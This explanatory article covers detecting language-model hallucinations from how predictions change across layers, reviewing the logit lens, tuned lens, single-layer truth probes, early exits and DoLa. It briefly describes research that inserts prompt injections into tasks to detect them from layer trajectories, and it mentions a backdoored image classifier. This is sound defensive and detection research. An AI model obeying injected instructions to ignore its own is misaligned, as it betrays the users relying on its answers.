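# Detecting hallucinations from how a language model's prediction changes across its layers

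## Reading a prediction at every layer

A large language model writes text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Some of this text is fluent but false, which researchers call hallucination. Some detectors check an answer against outside sources, or give the model the same question several times and look for disagreement. Others read the numbers inside the network while it writes or processes the answer.

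A few of these internal detectors track how a model's prediction changes from layer to layer. The model is a stack of layers, often about thirty, and researchers can decode an approximate prediction after each one. The sequence of these predictions, from the first layer to the last, is called the prediction trajectory. Researchers hope that a fabricated answer produces a different trajectory from a remembered one, for example because the most likely word changes shortly before the last layer. The value of this approach depends on whether an unstable trajectory reliably indicates a false answer, and whether using all the layers works better than using a single well-chosen one.

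The problem persists in the strongest models. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% on the firm's test of factual recall in November 2026. This means that on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, the model guessed when it could have declined. Only one other model answered more of the test's questions correctly, so wide knowledge does not by itself keep a model from guessing.

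In layer-by-layer detection, a hallucination is an answer that is factually wrong or unsupported. This definition covers two faults, and a detector that catches one may not catch the other. The first is a closed-book error, in which a model answering from memory, with no document in its input, gets a fact wrong. The second occurs when a model summarising an article contradicts it or adds to it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, point out that research on summaries counts an addition as a hallucination even when it is true.

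### Layers and the residual stream

The model splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a typical model with seven billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The vector at a token position after a given layer is called the hidden state of that position at that layer.

Each layer has two working parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward part transforms each position separately. Neither part replaces the hidden state; both add to it:

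x(l) = x(l−1) + attention output(l) + feed-forward output(l)

Here x(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Common open models have vocabularies of about 50,000 to 250,000 tokens.

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the final hidden state equals the hidden state at any earlier layer plus everything the later layers add. It therefore makes sense to ask what the model would have predicted if the later layers had added nothing.

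For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the relevant position is the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. An answer of several tokens has one trajectory per token, and a detector has to combine them, for example by averaging.

### The logit lens

The logit lens carries out that thought experiment. It takes the hidden state from an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final output step to it:

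p(l) = softmax( W · Norm( x(l) ) )

Norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector. W is the unembedding matrix, which turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. The formula gives the model's actual prediction at the last layer and an estimate at earlier layers.

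The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that the decoded distributions in GPT-2 approached the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. The method worked less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues examined why in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

The logit lens leaves out the later layers, which is harmless only if their contributions average out to roughly zero. Often they don't, and the lens then favours some tokens over others whatever the input. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution from the logit lens differed from the average final distribution by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues found a difference of 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two related models of very different sizes, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B.

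A second problem is drift, meaning that earlier layers may encode the same information differently from the final layer. The unembedding matrix is suited to the final layer's hidden states, so it may decode earlier ones less accurately. A few entries of the hidden state can also have very high variance at some layers but not others, which distorts the decoding further. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token under the logit lens was often just the input token.

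The logit lens can mislead a detector that looks for errors by counting changes of the top token. In one passage that Belrose and colleagues decoded from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The decoding would cause a detector to count many changes before that layer, whether the answer was true or false.

Belrose and colleagues argue against reading a logit-lens trajectory as a model changing its mind. An observer should not be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move, since the observer could then bet against the agent and win on average. Logit-lens readings do move predictably, because the same tokens begin with too much or too little probability every time.

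### The tuned lens

The remedy that Belrose and colleagues propose is a small learned correction for each layer, which they apply before the usual decoding:

TunedLens(x(l)) = LogitLens( A(l) · x(l) + b(l) )

The vector b(l) compensates for the average contribution of the missing layers. The matrix A(l) converts the hidden state into the form the final layer uses. According to the documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software, this matrix is needed because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next.

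To train the correction, the researchers run ordinary text through the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and adjust A and b until the lens output at each layer comes as close as possible to the model's final distribution. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

where P is the final distribution, Q is the distribution from the lens, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two are equal. A full set of corrections took under an hour to train on eight graphics processors.

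The corrected lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth. Because a learned correction can pick up incidental patterns, Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens decodes information the model relies on. They searched the hidden state for the directions that affected the lens output most, erased them one at a time, and ran the rest of the model. In Pythia 410M at layer 18, the directions that mattered most to the lens also mattered most to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They also found that a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. Anyone monitoring a model may therefore not need to retrain the lens each time its developers fine-tune it.

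The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final output, without labels for whether any text is true or false. It therefore estimates at each layer what the model will finally predict. If the model ends on a false answer, a good lens will converge on that answer. Using the trajectory to detect errors assumes that predictions change across layers differently for false answers than for true ones.

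### Measuring how a prediction changes

Suppose a vocabulary of three tokens, Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, and a model that must name the capital of Australia. The lens gives these probabilities:

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer, P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Final layer, Q | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The top token flips from Sydney to Canberra. A flip in the last layers is called a late flip. Researchers can also record the prediction depth, the layer from which the top token no longer changes.

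Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The formula is H(P) = −Σ P(i) · ln P(i), and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the early layer,

H(P) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats

and for the final layer,

H(Q) = 0.322 + 0.250 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats.

The entropy falls a little because the final distribution is more concentrated, but it doesn't reflect the change in the top answer. If the probabilities went from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the top answer would change and the entropy would stay the same.

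The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the two distributions directly. It uses their average, M, which is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) in the example:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M)

The two KL terms come to 0.090 and 0.097, so the JSD is about 0.093 nats. The JSD is zero for identical distributions and at most ln 2, about 0.693 nats. Unlike KL divergence, it does not depend on which distribution comes first.

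JSD can be large even when the top token stays the same. If the prediction sharpens from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the JSD is about 0.069 nats. Changing the top token by swapping the first two probabilities, from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), gives only 0.051. A detector built on JSD therefore responds to growing confidence as well as to a change of answer, and these could easily have opposite implications for whether the answer is true.

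The flip in the table corrects the prediction from the wrong city to the right one. If the labels of the first two columns were swapped, every number would stay the same, but the model would switch from the right answer to a wrong one. No formula that uses only these probabilities can distinguish the two cases. It can only detect a statistical tendency, if predictions change less smoothly across layers for false answers than for true ones in the models and questions that researchers test.

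### A probe on a single layer

The main alternative to tracking the prediction across layers is to train a classifier on the hidden state of one layer, without decoding it. Azaria and Mitchell built an influential version called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations).

The initial dataset contained 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, inventions and chemical elements. For five of the topics, the facts came from tables. A true statement, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", became false when its value was replaced with one from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT generated the statements for the sixth topic, general scientific facts, and two people checked them.

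Azaria and Mitchell fed each statement to a language model and recorded the hidden state of the statement's last token at one layer. They trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to take those 4,096 numbers and output the probability that the statement is true. They knew the labels because they had constructed the statements to be true or false. To keep the classifier from relying on facts about a topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn.

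They reasoned that the last layer mostly handles predicting the next token and the first layers handle low-level features of the text, but they had no theory that singled out one layer. So they trained separate classifiers on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 and compared their accuracy on held-out topics. The best layer was layer 20 in OPT-6.7b, with 71% accuracy, and layer 16 in Llama 2 7B, with 83%. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave accuracy barely above chance (50%).

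Choosing the best layer by its test results somewhat overstates how well it performs, because part of its lead may be luck. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data shapes what models know, uses SAPLMA and chooses the best layer by its results on a development set kept separate from the test set.

Later work suggests that the classifier can be even simpler. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared small neural networks with linear classifiers on three newer models of seven to eight billion parameters. The neural networks were rarely better. On the three natural-language benchmarks, the best layers were between 13 and 18 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models and between 19 and 25 of 28 in the Qwen model.

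"Knows" and "lying", the words in Azaria and Mitchell's title, are strong words for what a probe can establish. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information that separates true statements from false ones, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

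### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give a risk score and require a threshold above which an answer counts as suspect. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the score without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get higher risk scores than wrong ones, and reversing the sign of the score would improve the detector.

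Accuracy depends on the threshold a classifier uses, but AUROC does not. When Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA on statements that OPT-6.7b had written itself, the layer-28 classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but was right only 64% of the time with the usual threshold of 0.5. It ranked the statements fairly well but labelled about 70% of them true. Accuracy rose to 71% when they used part of the data to set a stricter threshold. Even with a high AUROC, a threshold that works on one set of questions may not work on new ones.

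AUROC can also help check whether closed-book errors and contradictions of a supplied text leave the same traces. Aiersilan tested whether hallucinations could be detected from the entropy of the model's attention, which measures how widely it spreads over the input. On a benchmark that places a relevant passage before each question, the first layer's entropy reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.94. On three benchmarks without a passage, the best of three layers reached between 0.49 and 0.77. This is probably because attention concentrates on the relevant words when a passage supports the answer, which can't happen without a passage.

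### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

Researchers can obtain the hidden states for an answer in two ways. In teacher-forced scoring, they append a finished answer from a benchmark to the question and record the model's states as it processes the text. In live generation, the model writes the answer itself, and someone then has to judge whether it is right. The network does the same arithmetic in both cases.

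That difference can change what a detector measures. Suppose the benchmark supplies "Sydney" where the model would have written "Canberra". "Sydney" then has a low probability at the final layer, and a detector can succeed just by picking up this mismatch. No such mismatch can occur in live generation if the model always writes its most probable token. The errors that users see are then tokens that the model itself ranked highest at the final layer.

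Teacher-forced scoring is popular because the labels come with the benchmark and researchers can pair a right and a wrong answer to every question. Aiersilan used this design and obtained AUROCs from 0.90 to 1.00 with linear probes, though the way a benchmark's creators write its wrong answers can raise such scores. In the same experiment, detectors that sample several fresh answers and measure their disagreement scored close to 0.5. Aiersilan attributes this to the design, in which the fresh answers depend only on the question, so their disagreement has little bearing on whether the supplied answer is true.

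Azaria and Mitchell tried both kinds of answer. For the second kind, they gave OPT-6.7b true sentences, let it write a sentence after each, and had three people fact-check the 245 statements it wrote. They trained the classifiers only on the original six topics. With a threshold of 0.5, the accuracies by layer were as follows:

| Layer (of 32) | OPT-6.7b, supplied statements | Llama 2 7B, supplied statements | OPT-6.7b, its own statements |
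|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.65 | **0.83** | 0.56 |
| 20 | **0.71** | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 28 | 0.65 | 0.73 | **0.64** |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Accuracy is lower on the model's own statements, though part of the drop may be because those sentences are vaguer. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. A bigger problem for a single-layer probe is that the best layer shifts from 20 to 28 within one model. Azaria and Mitchell had no good explanation for this shift and left combining several layers to future work.

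### Many layers or one

Because the best layer shifts, it helps to use a detector that reads every layer, since its designers don't need to know beforehand where the signal will be. But trajectories also have a weakness, which appeared in an experiment on detecting prompt injections rather than hallucinations. Prompt injections are passages in the input that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Belrose and colleagues inserted them into nine multiple-choice tasks for Pythia 12B and used the tuned lens to record the probability of each answer option at every layer. They then applied two standard outlier detectors, fitted only to normal trajectories, to find unusual ones. As a baseline, they measured how far the hidden state at the middle layer was from normal hidden states.

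The trajectories and the single layer both gave a perfect or nearly perfect AUROC on five tasks. The trajectories did clearly better on one task, ARC-Challenge, with 0.81 against 0.57 for the better of the two outlier detectors. The single layer did better on two others, with 1.00 against 0.74 on one of them. Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the methods would work better than either alone, because the middle-layer method uses thousands of dimensions from one layer, while the trajectory covers all the layers but keeps only a handful of numbers from each.

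## Early exits and prediction depth

The idea that a network's intermediate predictions can help reveal its errors came from research on saving computation, before today's large language models. If a network reaches its final answer at an early layer, it can stop there and skip the remaining layers, which is called an early exit. To decide when a network could stop, researchers had to track its predictions across layers. They found that a network is less likely to be right when its prediction settles late or its layers give different predictions.

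### Overthinking in image networks

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six small classifiers to each image-classification network they studied, after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. Each inner classifier turns the output of its layer into a probability for every class. In one version, they froze the original network and trained only the inner classifiers, so the network's own predictions stayed the same. Unlike the logit lens, these classifiers learn from true labels, so, like other probes, they can pick up information that the later layers don't use.

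Kaya and colleagues call it overthinking when an inner classifier gives the right answer before the final layer. Overthinking is wasteful if the final answer is also right and destructive if it is wrong. Their main example is the network VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The network misclassified 41% of the test images, and at least one inner classifier had been right in about two in five of those errors, or 16% of all test images. Across all their networks and datasets, this share of errors reached about half.

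These figures overstate what anyone could recover in practice, because choosing the right layer for each image requires knowing the answer. The inner classifiers also assigned an average probability of only about 0.3 to the right answers that later layers overturned, compared with about 0.6 for other right answers. A rule that stops at the first confident prediction would miss most of the overturned answers.

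Kaya and colleagues therefore built an error signal from the disagreement itself. Their confusion score adds up the distances between each inner prediction and the final one:

confusion(x) = Σ(i) Σ(k) | p_final(k) − p_i(k) |

Here p_i(k) is the probability that inner classifier i gives to class k. They then rescale the score by its mean and standard deviation on the training images. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the rescaled score averaged −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones, a difference of one standard deviation. The network's final confidence averaged 0.93 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones, a difference of less than one standard deviation.

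The confusion score also missed fewer errors than final confidence did. Only 5.5% of errors had a confusion score below the average for correct predictions, while 24% had a final confidence above the average for correct predictions. But this compares the scores at one cut-off each, and the two cut-offs may produce different numbers of false alarms. Confidence values tend to cluster near 1, so the average for correct predictions is probably lower than the typical value.

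The clearest example of predictions getting worse in late layers comes from a VGG-16 network that Kaya and colleagues examined. It had a planted backdoor that made it classify any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth inner classifier was still right 87% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final layer.

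### Prediction depth

The confusion score sums disagreement over the whole network. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, record only the layer where the prediction settles. They also studied image networks, but read each layer with a nearest-neighbour classifier. To classify an image at a given layer, this classifier finds the 30 training images with the closest hidden states at that layer and takes a vote among their labels.

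With this method, the prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer. If the votes at layers 1 to 5 are cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, and the final answer is cat, the prediction depth is 3. Layer 1 also voted for cat, but it doesn't count because the vote changed to dog at layer 2. The definition uses the network's answer, so anyone can compute the depth for a new image without knowing its true class.

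Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of a network, each on a random 90% of the training images, and examined the predictions for the images left out. On all four datasets, predictions that settled in earlier layers (a lower prediction depth) were more often right. Predictions settled in earlier layers for clear, typical images than for confusing or mislabelled ones. For images with a low prediction depth, the network's answer also tended to stop changing early in training.

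For each image, Baldock and colleagues defined the consensus class as the one that most of the 250 copies predicted. When the prediction depth was low, nearly all copies agreed on the consensus class, whether or not it was the true class. A low depth therefore indicates that other networks of the same kind would give the same answer, but that answer may be wrong.

To separate these cases, they compared an image's depth when they left it out of training with its depth when they included it:

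| Depth when left out | Depth when included | Kind of image | Prediction when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Nearly always right |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Nearly always wrong |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Usually wrong |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Varies from copy to copy |

Some photographs looked like a different class. For example, the networks classified birds flying against a blue sky as aeroplanes, early and consistently. A detector that flags predictions that settle late would miss these errors.

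Images that were ambiguous without their labels showed the opposite pattern, in which early layers favoured the true class and later layers moved away from it. For the 100 most extreme cases, the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network 25%. Using the early vote can't serve as a general correction, because Baldock and colleagues needed the true labels to find these images.

Greater prediction depth also tends to go with lower confidence at the final layer. In VGG-16 networks, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between the two highest final scores. The output therefore already contains some of the information that depth provides, and a trajectory detector is worth the extra work only if it outperforms final confidence.

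### Stopping early in a language model

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, applied early exits to text generation. Their method, CALM, runs on a version of the T5 language model with eight layers in the part that writes the text. They trained the model so that every one of these layers could predict the next token. After each layer, CALM computes a confidence measure, and if the value reaches a threshold, the model outputs its current top token and skips the remaining layers. Schuster and colleagues tried three measures:

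- The softmax gap is the difference between the two highest probabilities at the current layer.
- Hidden-state saturation is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the current layer and the previous one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
- A trained linear classifier estimates from the hidden state whether the current top token is the one the final layer would choose.

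The threshold controls a trade-off between speed and fidelity. To set it, the user chooses a tolerance δ, which is how far the early-exit text may differ on average from the text of the full model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user also chooses ε, the acceptable risk that the calibration goes wrong. CALM starts with a strict threshold and lowers it in small steps. At each step it runs both versions of the model on n calibration prompts, computes their average difference Ê, and tests whether this is convincingly below δ:

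p = exp( −2n · max(0, δ − Ê)² )

If p is at most ε, the threshold passes and CALM tries the next one down. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. Suppose n is 1,000, δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05. An average difference of 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.007 and passes. An average difference of 0.07 gives p ≈ 0.165 and fails, because with 1,000 prompts a true average above 0.1 could still produce that result. (Schuster and colleagues use a somewhat tighter bound in practice.)

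CALM then guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text is at most δ. This guarantee covers agreement with the full model but not truth. If the full model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an early exit that gives the same answer satisfies the guarantee. CALM can also use reference texts written by people, but it then only limits how much worse the early-exit text may score than the full model's text, so an early exit isn't penalized for repeating the full model's errors.

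With a tolerance of 0.1 for differences from the full model's text, exiting early based on the softmax gap used an average of 5.73 of the eight layers for summarising news articles, 3.35 for translating into French and 1.65 for answering questions about a passage. Hidden-state saturation did much worse on the longer texts, using all eight layers for summaries and 7.68 for translations, so the stability of the hidden state was a poor guide even to the model's own final output. Both measures left plenty of room for improvement, since a rule given the final layer's choice in advance needed only about 1.5 layers per token for summaries.

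In newer models, early exits can skip fewer layers without much loss of accuracy. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, using an exit rule with advance access to the final layer's output. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the rule skipped 4.69% of the layers in Llama 2 7B, 0.18% in Llama 3 8B and none in Qwen2-7B. These models had no special training for early exits, unlike the T5 model in CALM. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b was an exception, at 7.26%.

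In most of the newer models, the hidden states and predictions came to resemble the final ones only near the last layers. The way the hidden states changed across layers also varied little between inputs, so it depends largely on the model. If nearly every token's prediction settles late in a model, late settling can't distinguish that model's false answers from its true ones.

### Depth and difficulty in language models

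Belrose and colleagues applied prediction depth to language models, using the tuned lens instead of nearest-neighbour votes. For each question in eleven multiple-choice tasks, they compared the prediction depth in Pythia 12B with the point in training after which the model's answer stopped changing. They located that point using 143 saved versions of the model. The rank correlation between the two was positive on every task, ranging from 0.156 to 0.660. With the logit lens, it was lower on eight of the eleven tasks and negative on two, so a poor lens can reverse the apparent relationship.

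Neither quantity depends on whether the answer is right. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions with four options each, the model answered only 21.4% correctly, which is no better than guessing. The correlation between the two quantities was still 0.498, so questions whose answers took longer to settle during training also tended to take more layers to settle.

The prompt-injection experiment, in which Belrose and colleagues looked for unusual trajectories, has a related limitation. Detection was nearly perfect on tasks where the injected instruction pushed accuracy far below chance, such as the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where accuracy fell from 67.1% to zero. On the science questions of SciQ, accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 62.6%, and the tuned-lens detectors had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64. The detectors' normal examples included questions that the model got wrong, so the experiment is evidence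 only about detecting manipulated inputs, not ordinary errors.

Researchers disagree about whether language models use more layers for harder problems. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty by changing how many family relations a model must combine. In an easy prompt, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The hardest prompts had chains of ten relations. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens showed accuracy starting to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference.

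Two earlier studies found no such adaptation. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models used about the same share of their layers for everyday language understanding, grade-school mathematics and competition problems. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) concludes that the Llama and Qwen models it covers don't adjust their computation to a problem's complexity. According to Curth and colleagues, both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, whereas their own test used a single answer token. Averaging could hide a difference that affects only a few important tokens, so the results may be compatible.

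Curth and colleagues also found late changes with no obvious connection to knowledge. In almost all the models, the total probability of family words dipped again in the last layers. On the longest chains, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy reached 50% at intermediate layers but was only 10% at the final layer, where its top token was often a blank to fill in. The researchers suspect accuracy dropped partly because the model's later training had accustomed it to prompt formats they didn't use. A detector that counts late flips would flag these answers, even though the prompt format may have caused the flips.

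### Trajectory scores and final confidence

If depth and final confidence overlap, the obvious test is to compare them as error detectors on the same predictions. Rathi (2026) did this in *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, using the logit lens on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers. Rathi gave the model sentences from news, scientific texts, children's stories and social media, and recorded the rank of the correct next token at every layer. The trajectory score combines how steadily the rank improves, how early the token enters the top 100, and the share of layers at which it is in the top ten.

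On 32,453 tokens, the trajectory score had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final softmax probability. Rathi also examined tokens whose rank improved sharply only in the last quarter of the layers. The model's final prediction was wrong for 86.1% of these, even when Rathi counted synonyms and words with similar vectors as correct.

This comparison can't show that trajectories detect errors better, because the score requires the correct next token, which a detector in use doesn't have. Using that token also gives the score an advantage. The feature with most of the weight (0.861) is the correct token's presence in the top ten across layers, and a token that is there at most layers is more likely to be the model's top prediction at the end. Rathi fitted the weights on the full corpus, so the AUROC was not measured on held-out data. For tokens with a softmax probability between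 0.4 and 0.6, where a second signal would be most useful, softmax had an AUROC of 0.837 and the trajectory score had 0.601.

"Wrong" in this project also means failing to match the next word of an existing text, which is different from stating a falsehood because many sentences can continue in several ways. But Rathi's breakdown by word type is useful for interpreting other detectors. The rank of the correct token stabilised at layer 21.9 on average for conjunctions and at layer 27.9 for proper nouns. Answers to factual questions are often names, so stabilising late may be normal for the tokens that a hallucination detector must classify.

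Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, developed a score that doesn't need the correct answer. Their hypothesis is that a model is more certain of a token when its prediction emerges early and stays stable. They found trajectories of decoded probabilities too noisy, so they measure the cosine similarity s(l) between the hidden state at layer l and the one at the last layer, L. They then locate the layer τ at which the curve of similarities bends most sharply, and compute two numbers:

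stability = 1 − variance of s(1), …, s(τ)

convergence = average change in s per layer from τ to L

The token's score is the average of the two, and a high score is meant to indicate confidence. The score for the whole answer is a weighted sum of the token scores.

The convergence formula fits the hypothesis poorly because it can give higher confidence to a token that stays far from its final state for longer. The changes in similarity from layer to layer add up to the total change, and the similarity at the last layer is always 1, so the formula reduces to (1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ). In a model with 32 layers, a bend at layer 20 with a similarity of 0.4 gives 0.6/12 = 0.05, while a bend at layer 28 with the same similarity gives 0.6/4 = 0.15.

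The combined score nevertheless performed well on answers that the models wrote themselves. Bu and colleagues tested six Qwen and Llama models on four question-answering datasets, and their score had a higher AUROC than six other uncertainty measures in all 24 combinations. Its highest AUROC was 0.837, for Llama 8B on the Natural Questions dataset, where the next-best measure reached 0.775. The score also requires only one answer, while some of the other measures require sampling several.

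It is less clear why the method works. For Qwen 7B on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, stability alone had an AUROC of 0.511 and convergence alone 0.474, both close to chance, but combining them gave 0.767. Bu and colleagues attribute this to the two parts complementing each other. Each part may cancel noise in the other, but they don't test for this. They also don't compare the method with a single-layer probe, so their results can't show whether tracking the prediction across layers works better than reading one layer.

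### Late settling in right answers

In models that reason at length before answering, late settling can accompany success. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed the JSD between each layer's logit-lens distribution and the final distribution. They count a token as settled at the first layer where this divergence is 0.5 or less, and call the token deep-thinking if that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the network. They then measured the share of deep-thinking tokens in each answer from eight versions of reasoning models to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

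Answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more accurate. The correlation averaged 0.687 over 32 combinations of model and benchmark and was negative in only two. The relationship is probably weaker for individual answers, because Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups and correlated the group averages, which removes the variation within each group.

They also used the measure to choose among answers to the same question, which keeps the difficulty constant. With 48 answers per question from gpt-oss-120b, a majority vote among the half with the most late-settling tokens solved 94.7% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48.

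One of their examples may explain the reversed direction. Words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. An answer with many late-settling tokens may therefore contain more calculation and less filler.

The depth at which a prediction settles is thus better evidence of difficulty than of error. Difficulty and error coincide when a model fails mostly on hard questions, as the image networks did. But a model's prediction can also settle late on the correct answer to a hard step, or settle early on a wrong answer, as when the image networks classified birds in a blue sky as aeroplanes.

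## DoLa and the divergence between early and final predictions

A prediction may also change late because the model is retrieving a fact. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, proposes a way of choosing the next token based on this idea. The method aims to prevent errors rather than flag them, but it measures how far an early prediction is from the final one. Other researchers have tried to use this and related measures as warnings of a false answer.

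### How DoLa chooses a token

DoLa first applies the logit lens to a set of early layers and calculates the JSD between each early distribution q_j and the final distribution q_N. It then picks the layer M with the largest divergence:

M = the layer j with the highest JSD(q_N, q_j)

The reasoning is that the prediction changes most after this layer, so the later layers have probably added factual knowledge. DoLa searches only the even-numbered layers within one range, which the researchers choose with validation data. For the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, the range is either layers 0 to 15 or layers 16 to 31, counting the word embedding as layer 0.

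Next, DoLa scores each token x by how much its log-probability rises between layer M and the final layer:

F(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x)

A softmax turns these scores into new probabilities. Its exponential undoes the logarithm, so each token's new probability is proportional to q_N(x) / q_M(x).

Ratios are unreliable for very improbable tokens, so DoLa also applies a plausibility cut-off. It keeps only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the highest one. Suppose the model must name the capital of Australia:

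| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer M | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| Final layer | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Ratio | 0.9 | 8 | 1 | 100 |

The cut-off is 0.045, which removes "teapot" despite its ratio of 100. The other three tokens get new probabilities of 0.09, 0.81 and 0.10, so the answer changes from Sydney to Canberra. The cut-off also keeps easy predictions from changing. If the final layer gives one token a probability of 0.95, no other token can reach the cut-off of 0.095, so that token is chosen even if its probability has barely changed since layer M.

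This calculation doesn't take into account which city is right. If the later layers had raised Sydney's probability from 0.05 to 0.40 while Canberra's stayed near 0.5, DoLa would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct misinformation that a model learned in training.

DoLa did improve the original LLaMA models' results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points in four models, for example from 26.9% to 40.8% in LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-33B dated the official signing of the Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776, with ordinary decoding and to the correct date, August 2, 1776, with DoLa. But on a question about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment with ordinary decoding and gave a false answer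 with DoLa.

DoLa's accuracy depends on which earlier layer it contrasts with the final one. Chuang and colleagues also tested it on FACTOR, in which a model must pick the true continuation of a passage. On the news questions, LLaMA-13B scored 61.1% with ordinary decoding, 62.5% with DoLa and 53.8% when the contrasting layer was chosen at random. In the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, DoLa reduced accuracy from 41.0% to 22.2%, perhaps because a small model has too little factual knowledge for its layers to differ usefully.

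### Divergence as a sign of recall

The motivation for DoLa came from observing LLaMA-7B answer a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. For the tokens of "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the divergence from the final prediction was still very high in the upper layers. For words such as "was", "the" and "in", and for phrases copied from the question, the divergence became very small from the middle layers onwards.

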